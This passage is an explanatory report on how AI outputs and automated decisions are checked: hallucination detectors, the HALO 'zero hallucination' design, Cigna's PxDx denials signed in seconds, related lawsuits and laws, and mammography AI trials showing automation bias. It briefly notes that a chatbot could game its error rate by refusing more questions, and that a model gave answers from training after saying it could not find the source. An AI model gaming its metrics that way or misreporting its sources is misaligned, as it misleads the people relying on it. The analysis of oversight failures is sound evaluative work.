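A support check will also pass a claim that repeats a mistake in the source, and it can pass an answer that omits something important, such as an exception that shortens a deadline. Comparing the answer with a complete reference answer, as in the Singapore Airlines test, would reveal the omission, but a live system has no reference answer for a new question.

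### Do repeated answers agree?

If a model is guessing, it may answer differently when asked again. A program can therefore check for guessing by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, without needing a source or a reference answer.

Comparing the exact words would not work well, because "thirty days" and "a month" may mean the same thing and "30 days" and "90 days" do not. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread:

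H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the program adds up the terms for all the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about a filing deadline ten times. Seven answers say 30 days, two say 60 and one says 90:

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers score 0, and ten answers that all differ in meaning score 2.30, the maximum for ten. A developer can set a limit, such as 0.5, and have the system withhold any answer that scores above it. The score does not show which group of answers is right, so the deadline could be 60 days even though most of the answers give 30 days.

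Semantic entropy's biggest weakness is that ten identical answers score 0 even if all are wrong. The ten wrong answers about housing vouchers that The Markup's staff got from New York's chatbot would score 0. Adding the one correct answer that another reporter received would raise the score only to 0.30, still below a limit of 0.5.

Retrieval can make wrong answers more consistent. If the system finds the same outdated page every time, the model will probably repeat its outdated deadline. The test can also miss real uncertainty by chance. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will give ten matching answers about 35% of the time. Asking more times reduces this risk but costs more. The program that groups the answers can also make mistakes.

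Agreement between model outputs is also a poor substitute for a reference answer. An earlier dataset had labelled AI statements about legal cases by whether two outputs agreed. Before using 300 of these statements, Liu and colleagues checked them against Westlaw and corrected labels where necessary. They found only 42 with no hallucination.

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, also looks for inconsistency between repeated answers. Other methods compare a single answer with a source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these on 2,700 AI responses in which people had marked the false or unsupported parts. One was an LLM judge, and the other used simple rules to check the response's arithmetic and look for its details in the source.

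The comparison used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad response as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The rules scored 0.640, and judges based on two different models scored 0.846 and 0.843. Both judges clearly outperformed the rules, but the test did not include semantic entropy, so it can't show which approach is best overall.

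### Does the answer follow written rules?

Some requirements are precise enough for software to check without a language model. A program can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total and that the due date comes after the invoice date. In legal research, it could reject any statement that a state court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Westlaw's tool made this error about the Nebraska Supreme Court.

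Rules can also block answers that are true. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If a user asks about treatment, a medically correct reply could still break the law or professional standards, and neither a support check nor a consistency check would catch it. A rule can limit the assistant to approved subjects, but software often needs a language model to recognise the subject, and the model may misidentify it.

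Written rules can help with omissions too. A law firm could require every answer about a deadline to name the jurisdiction, the event that starts the time limit and the date of the source. The program can then reject an answer that lacks any of them. But it can't check whether the jurisdiction is correct unless it has that information from somewhere else.

The main gap in rule-based checks is errors that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An invoice can add up but belong to another customer, and an answer can contain every required element but give the wrong deadline. The rules also go out of date, as reference answers do.

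### What a detector lets through

An organisation needs to know how many errors still reach its users, whichever check it uses. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones, 170 in all, and passes the other 830. Of those 830 answers, 20 are wrong, or about 2.4%.

The detector has cut the error rate in answers users see from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of its flags are false alarms. At a million answers a month, 20,000 wrong ones would still reach users.

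Most detectors produce a score, and the organisation chooses the threshold at which an answer is too risky to send. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also blocks more good answers. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other two rows show plausible results for the same detector at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Right answers blocked | Answers sent | Wrong answers among those sent |
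|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 18 | 932 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Middle | 80 | 90 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| Strict | 95 | 270 | 635 | 5 (0.8%) |

The share of questions that get an answer is called coverage. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one reduces coverage from 93% to 83%. It blocks 30 more wrong answers and 72 more right ones, or 2.4 right answers for each wrong one. Moving from the middle to the strict threshold blocks only 15 more wrong answers and another 180 right ones, or 12 right answers for each wrong one. The strict threshold makes sense if a wrong answer does more than 12 times as much harm as withholding a right one. That could easily be true of a court deadline, but probably not of a shop's opening hours.

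A flag's value also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the detector at the middle threshold would catch 8 of them and block 99 right answers. About 93% of its flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them carefully. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset that Liu and colleagues built contained an error. A careful lawyer's brief would have a far lower error rate, so a much smaller share of a detector's flags would be right than in their test.

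### Declining to answer

When a detector flags an answer, the system can search again or abstain, either by passing the question to a person or by telling the user that it can't answer.

Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining answers only if the system withholds answers that are more likely to be wrong. Blocking 170 answers at random in the example above would leave the error rate at 10%. In the Stanford study, Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of questions without a complete answer, largely because it searched a limited collection of articles rather than cases and statutes. Yet about 45% of its remaining responses were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI, which left far fewer questions incomplete. A lawyer who saw Practical Law decline so many questions might reasonably have assumed that its remaining answers were reliable.

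A system can also combine an abstention with an answer. In the Vals test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from what it had learned in training. These responses earned partial marks. A lawyer may find them a useful start, but someone without legal training may pay more attention to the answer than to the warning.

The Lexis+ AI survey, by contrast, gave no sign that it might have missed a state. A better survey would put each state under "yes", "no" or "could not determine". Lawyers would then know which states to check themselves, and researchers could measure how often the tool was wrong when it gave a definite answer.

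A refusal leaves the user without an answer, which is especially hard if she has a deadline and can't afford a lawyer. The system can still help by telling her where it looked, what was missing and who might be able to assist her. The organisation should also track refusals, since a developer could otherwise lower a chatbot's error rate by making it refuse more questions.

### A claim of "zero hallucination"

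Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They accept that any language model can hallucinate, but argue that the system around it can provide "zero hallucination" by stopping false answers before users see them. Their design, HALO, combines approved documents, a fixed workflow, several checks, the option not to answer, detailed records and continuous monitoring.

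Ordinary software can enforce some of these checks, but many still depend on a model or on a threshold that someone has to choose.

| Part of the design | What the software can enforce | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved documents | The system searches only that collection | Whether it finds the right passage, and whether the passage is correct |
| Fixed workflow | The model can't add steps or exceed a set number of calls | What the model writes within a step |
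| Matching values to the source | A value that is not in the document gets a low score | Whether a value that is there is the right one |
| Arithmetic and date rules | The figures agree with each other | Whether they are the true figures |
| LLM judge | Every answer gets a score | Whether the score is right |
| Abstention | No answer below the threshold reaches the user | How many wrong answers score above it |

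Suppose a model reads a total of €1,234.56 from an invoice. The matching program gives 0.30 for finding that exact figure in the document, 0.40 for finding it beside a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size, which adds up to 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the figure is not in the document and scores only 0.30, for its format and size.

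This is a good way to catch a swapped digit. But if the model picks up last month's balance from elsewhere on the same invoice, the figure will match the text and have a valid format and a plausible size. It will score 0.60 even though it is wrong, and whether it passes will depend on the threshold.

HALO also argues that several layers let through fewer errors than one, because an error has to get past them all. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together let through only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. Averaging the scores from HALO's matching rules and an LLM judge gave slightly worse results than the judge alone (0.841 against 0.846 with one model). The paper concludes that a plain average is the wrong way to combine the two, which is fair, but it does not test a better one.

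Of their 2,700 test responses, 34.9% contained a hallucination. Using the matching rules to withhold the riskiest half lowered the rate to 24.0% among the rest. About 320 hallucinated responses would still have reached users, and the system would have withheld about 730 good ones.

The researchers had also chosen a threshold in advance, using separate data. At that threshold, the rules caught 84.2% of the hallucinated responses, but only 41.5% of the responses they flagged were hallucinated. These figures imply that the system would withhold about 71% of all responses, and that about 19% of those it sent would still contain a hallucination.

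The paper describes the rules as strong on text written from structured records, such as database entries, where their F1 score was 0.776. But its published figures imply that about 64% of those responses contained a hallucination, so a program that flagged every response without reading it would do about as well, with a score of 0.78. The rules came close to doing the same, since they flagged about 93% of the responses.

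The test may be unfair to HALO in some ways. The responses came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The researchers used a simplified version of the matching program and give no abstention results for the LLM judge, which was the better detector. They acknowledge that they tested only two of the six layers and that some errors will still get through.

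Even the paper's invented example falls short of the paper's title. In it, an insurer's system starts with a hallucination rate of 28%, which HALO's automatic repairs reduce to 8%. Correctness rises to 88%, below the insurer's target of 90%, and the new version goes live anyway. The paper doesn't report what share of questions the whole system answers or what share of those answers are wrong, and a buyer would need both figures to judge the real product.

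## Health insurance claims and the doctor's sign-off

When an automatic check flags a case, the system often passes it to a person, and the organisation can then tell its customers that a person made the decision. The value of that assurance depends on what the person does. The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign denials produced by a program called PxDx, and reporters later saw records of how long the doctors took to sign them.

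PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is rule-based software. It applies a list that people wrote and does not learn from data. The doctors' sign-off still has the same problem as human review of an AI system, because a reviewer can approve a recommendation without reading it, whatever kind of program produced it.

### How PxDx denied a claim

The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica described the process in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. The reporters used internal Cigna documents and interviews with former executives and doctors, several of whom stayed anonymous.

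After a patient had a test or treatment, the patient's doctor sent Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it accepted each procedure as medically necessary. If the codes matched the list, Cigna's software paid the bill. If they didn't, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical directors signed these denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Each patient got a letter with a doctor's name on it.

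Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got one of these letters after a blood test for persistent bone pain confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect whether he had one. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test.

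According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 14 people.

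Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the time Cigna recorded per claim. ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured that time. The 1.2 seconds may include more than the click, because the doctor's figure of 50 claims in 10 seconds works out at 0.2 seconds each.

The process was meant to be cheap. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated in a presentation that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An insurer that counts only its own money would not pay for an ordinary review to save $135. Its calculation leaves out the cost of a wrong denial, which the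 patient or the clinic bears.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap services, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense, as Cigna says, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, and the label doesn't affect whether a doctor read the claim.

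Cigna has a better case on other points. In its statement on the process, it says that 94% of the claims that go through PxDx are approved automatically and that less than 1% of all its claims are denied. PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so a denial doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Patients who used a clinic in Cigna's network should not be billed for the denied service, though van Terheyden was billed for his test. Cigna also says that PxDx covered only about 50 services and sent a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would finish a batch of 50 in a minute.

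If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that the software did not pay, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months. The 94% payment rate measures only the software's decisions. Judging the doctors would require knowing how many of the remaining claims they chose to pay. ProPublica saw a spreadsheet listing the number of cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these cases were all denials.

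The two sides also disagree about what the doctors saw. ProPublica's sources said that medical directors saw no patient records, and that the claims lacked basic details such as the patient's gender. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers wrote that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Even on this account, a doctor could sign a denial without seeing the patient's medical history. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

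### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and others joined later, bringing the total to six. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd decided which of their legal claims could go forward. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) assumes for most purposes that the patients' allegations are true, as courts do when deciding such motions, so it is not a finding that Cigna's doctors failed to review insurance claims.

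The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx and approved the denials. Drozd disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If the patients prove their allegations, a doctor's signature alone won't show that Cigna kept its promise.

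The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also removed three of the six patients from the claims about PxDx. A Cigna doctor had stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that the company had no such letters for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. A patient usually can't see how an insurer reached its decision, so she may need the insurer's own records to show that a computer made it.

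By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The stipulation names only two of the original patients as plaintiffs. The parties asked the judge to give them until 15 October to finish questioning Cigna's last company witness, and to give the patients until 29 October to ask for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of others whose claims Cigna denied using PxDx. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses.

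### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a tool called nH Predict. It predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, whereas PxDx compares two codes.

The plaintiffs include the families of patients who have died. They allege that the insurer used an AI algorithm to improperly withhold cover for care after a hospital stay, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the federal health insurance that mainly serves older people. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the remaining dispute, much like the Cigna case, concerns a promise in the plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions.

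UnitedHealth has publicly replied that nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care and does not decide coverage. If that is true, the plaintiffs would have to show that employees followed the prediction so closely that it decided cases in practice. Evidence might include how often employees departed from the predicted date and what happened to those employees when they did.

No court has yet ruled on who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the patients pursue those based on the plan documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records about whether the company designed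 the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

The latest rulings are procedural. UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The patients objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that the court allowed the defence on 1 September 2026 and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts.

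### What a reviewer needs

Even with ten minutes for each claim, Cigna's doctors would nearly always have reached the same answer as the software if they still saw only the codes and the coverage policy, because they would have been making the same comparison. Van Terheyden needed the test because of his bone pain, and a doctor could learn about that only from his records or from his own physician. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the recommendation. Looking at that evidence before the recommendation should also reduce automation bias.

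The reviewer then needs enough time to use the evidence. The time needed depends on the case, and an organisation can estimate it by timing careful reviewers on a sample of real files. If a careful review takes four minutes, a doctor can do about 100 in a seven-hour day. A manager who sends her 1,000 a day makes it impossible for her to review most of them carefully.

The reviewing doctor also has to be competent in the right subject. A medical licence does not make a skin specialist a good judge of whether someone needs nerve tests. A reviewer who is in doubt must be able to ask the patient's doctor rather than guess.

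Authority is harder to check from outside. A reviewer has it if she can reject the software's recommendation without a manager's approval. Cigna's lawyers wrote that the medical directors could approve a denial if they agreed with it, so presumably they could also refuse to. But if the software lets a director deny 50 claims with one click and makes her open a file and write a reason to pay a single claim, refusing is much more work than agreeing.

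That extra work is a small penalty for disagreeing, and pay or performance reviews can add to it. Cigna's medical directors got a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for being slow, but a doctor who opened the files would have looked worse on the scorecard than one who didn't. The scorecard apparently did not track denials that turned out to be wrong.

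### Measuring the review

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are doing anything useful, and most ways of checking cost little compared with a lawsuit.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody can have read the file | A long time may only mean that the file was open on a screen |
| Disagreement rate | How often reviewers change the result | A low rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is reading |
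| Blind second review | How many decisions were wrong, and how many errors the first reviewer caught | The second reviewer can be wrong too |
| Planted errors | The reviewers' catch rate on known errors | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Particular denials that did not survive a second look | Few people appeal, and they may not be typical |

An average review time can hide very short reviews. If doctors gave one claim in a hundred a full minute, an overall average of 1.2 seconds would leave about 0.6 seconds for each of the others. The organisation should therefore look at the whole spread of times, particularly how many cases took less time than a person would need to read the file.

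The disagreement rate means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose 5% of its recommended denials are wrong and reviewers overturn 0.1% of all recommended denials. Even if all those reversals are correct, the reviewers catch only 2% of the errors. If only 0.1% of the recommended denials are wrong, the same disagreement rate could mean that the reviewers catch every error.

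A blind second review can estimate how often the first reviewer catches the software's errors. The organisation draws a random sample of the claims that the software marked for denial, including any that the first reviewer decided to pay. It gives the full files to other doctors without showing them the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose they review 500 claims and conclude that 50 should have been paid, of which the first reviewer had paid 5. The software was wrong on about 10% of the claims it marked for denial, and the first reviewer caught about 10% of those errors. With only 50 errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but that is precise enough to show that the checkpoint is failing.

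Two doctors should read each disputed file, since they may disagree about what is medically necessary. If they can't agree, the organisation should count the case separately rather than treat either answer as correct.

Planted errors are useful where real errors are too rare for a sample to contain many. The organisation adds claims that a careful reviewer ought to pay, marks them for denial as the software would, and counts how many of these denials the reviewers stop. If they miss all of 30 independent cases, the formula for a clean test, with catches counted in place of errors, gives a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on their catch rate. Each planted claim needs a realistic file, and the system has to remove it before sending any letters. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants claims, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, in which case the measured catch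 rate holds only while the planting continues.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Appeals are convenient evidence because they already exist. After ProPublica's report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House committee that oversees health policy, wrote to Cigna about them. ProPublica reports that she cited a reversal rate on appeal of about 80% for a different kind of denial, an insurer's refusal to authorise treatment in advance. She argued that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

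The 80% reversal rate came from other denials, and it counts only denials that people appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all PxDx denials were wrong. In one document, Cigna estimated that just 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 1,000 people receive one, 50 appeal and 40 win, the reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has rechecked the other 950 denials. The share of the 1,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if all 950 were right, to 99%, if all 950 were wrong.

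People also choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case have more reason to. Both rows below give 50 appeals and 40 reversals, assuming that the appeal always reaches the right answer:

| Wrong denials among 1,000 | Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | Share of rightly denied patients who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 1.25% | 80% |
| 800 | 5% | 5% | 80% |

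The insurer is wrong 20% of the time in the first row and 80% in the second, but we can't distinguish the two cases from the reversal rate. The rate can also understate the insurer's errors, because people who are too ill to fill in forms may have had good claims. And when a bill is a few hundred dollars, many patients will pay it rather than appeal.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. Cigna's lawyers point out that its doctors can overturn a denial when the patient sends new information. If the clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, the software correctly handled the claim it received. A failed appeal also doesn't show the denial was right, as van Terheyden found when the second Cigna doctor turned him down.

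To find the error rate, the insurer has to include people who didn't appeal, for example through a blind second review of a random sample. Appeals can still reveal patterns. If most of the reversals involve one test, the list of accepted diagnoses may contain a mistake, and correcting it would help patients who never appealed.

### What the law asks for

Some Cigna executives worried that PxDx fell into a "legal gray zone". A former official who helped conceive the system said the executives asked the company's lawyers, who approved it. When ProPublica described the process to regulators, the Maryland Insurance Administration replied that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which calls for reviewers to be objective and flexible in each case.

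When the lawsuit began, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny care as medically unnecessary. On its face, the section specifies who may deny care but doesn't describe what that person has to do. Drozd nevertheless read it as requiring more. He found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, partly because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software.

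A newer California law, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025 and is more specific. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only two codes and a policy would have trouble meeting this standard, even if she spent a long time reviewing them. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that its program isn't an algorithm.

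SB 1120 requires the clinician to review particular evidence rather than just sign off, and it requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically. But it doesn't set a minimum review time for clinicians or say how many of the software's mistakes they must catch, and it doesn't require insurers to test whether clinicians notice those mistakes. An insurer could show a doctor the full file, record that she considered it, and still send her more cases than she can review carefully.

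Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring human oversight to be effective. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

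These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs, though the Act contains little about her workload or about penalties for disagreeing with the system. It also sets no numerical threshold for "effective". A company could meet many of the requirements with good design, training records and a stop button without finding out how many errors its reviewers catch. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

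It is doubtful whether Article 14 would apply to a European version of PxDx. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Its list of high-risk uses includes health insurance pricing and risk assessment, and public bodies' decisions about benefits and healthcare, but doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision to deny a claim.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

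## Mammogram screening and where to place the human reader

Cigna had its doctors review claims after the software did and gave them little to look at. Breast screening programmes have tried putting the human reader at other points in the process. The evidence on these arrangements is much better than the evidence on insurance claims, because researchers can find out later which women had cancer.

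### Two readers for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In Germany the two work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. Either radiologist can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

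*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do nearly 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so screening programmes have reason to reserve second readings for the mammograms where they are most likely to help.

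### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested one way of doing this at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Another 172 women declined to take part. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

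In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. If the program failed to score an examination, it got the standard double reading.

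For scores of 8 and above, the program marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists were told to read the mammogram first without these marks and turn them on at the end. They could see the risk score from the start, so their first opinion was not fully independent of the software.

A radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the score determined only which ones got a second reader. Lång and colleagues report how well it separated the first 39,996 women in the AI group, of whom 306 had no score:

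| Risk score | Share of women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2% | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 76.2% | 6 | about 5,000 |

The programme gave a second reading to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers it found. Extending second readings to scores of 8 and 9 would have covered 98% of those cancers, but more than three times as many women would have needed a second reading.

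These shares are somewhat inflated because they leave out the cancers that screening didn't find. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara in which only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings had scored 10. Adding those cancers at the rate the trial later observed would lower the 85% to roughly 77%.

### More cancers found with less reading

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, published the results for all the women:

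| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in cancers found is 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

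The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software placed in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 72% of those they recalled from that group had cancer. Some of those they didn't recall may have had it too.

The trial compared two complete methods, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores, the marks on the images or the instruction about the highest-risk women. It also used one make of X-ray machine and one AI program, and all the reading took place at one centre.

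### Why interval cancers are the telling measure

The number of cancers found at screening leaves out the ones that radiologists missed. It can also rise because screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have made women ill. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the women didn't need.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. They occur among women the programme cleared, including those with low risk scores whose mammograms only one radiologist read. If AI-supported screening were missing dangerous cancers, many of them would later be diagnosed as interval cancers. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms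 by radiologists and AI*.

Screening can't prevent all interval cancers, because some grow between two screenings. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of unavoidable cases, so a large difference between the groups would come from how radiologists read the mammograms.

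*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support narrowly met that standard.

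Diagnostic Imaging (2026) summarised this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show that AI support was better.

Screening found 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The difference may overstate the benefit of AI, because finding harmless cancers would also raise the figure. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have shown up at a later screening or never caused trouble. The trial found no increase in the least dangerous type of very early cancer, which is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. The next rounds of screening should help show how much overdiagnosis there was, because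 cancers that radiologists found early will be missing from the later counts.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines what radiologists do when the software is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

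| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

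These figures would not carry over directly to a clinic. The AI system was pretend, and 30% of its suggestions after the first 10 were wrong, which would probably get a real product withdrawn. No patient's health depended on the answers. A rating one step away from the right one counted as an error even if it wouldn't have changed whether the woman was recalled. And if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the rest, that difficulty would explain part of the gap.

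A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by using a commercial AI product and comparing the same readers with and without it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that 10 readers from England's breast screening programme took part, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

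When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. False alarms from the AI did not mislead them in the same way, and they were better at clearing healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked something.

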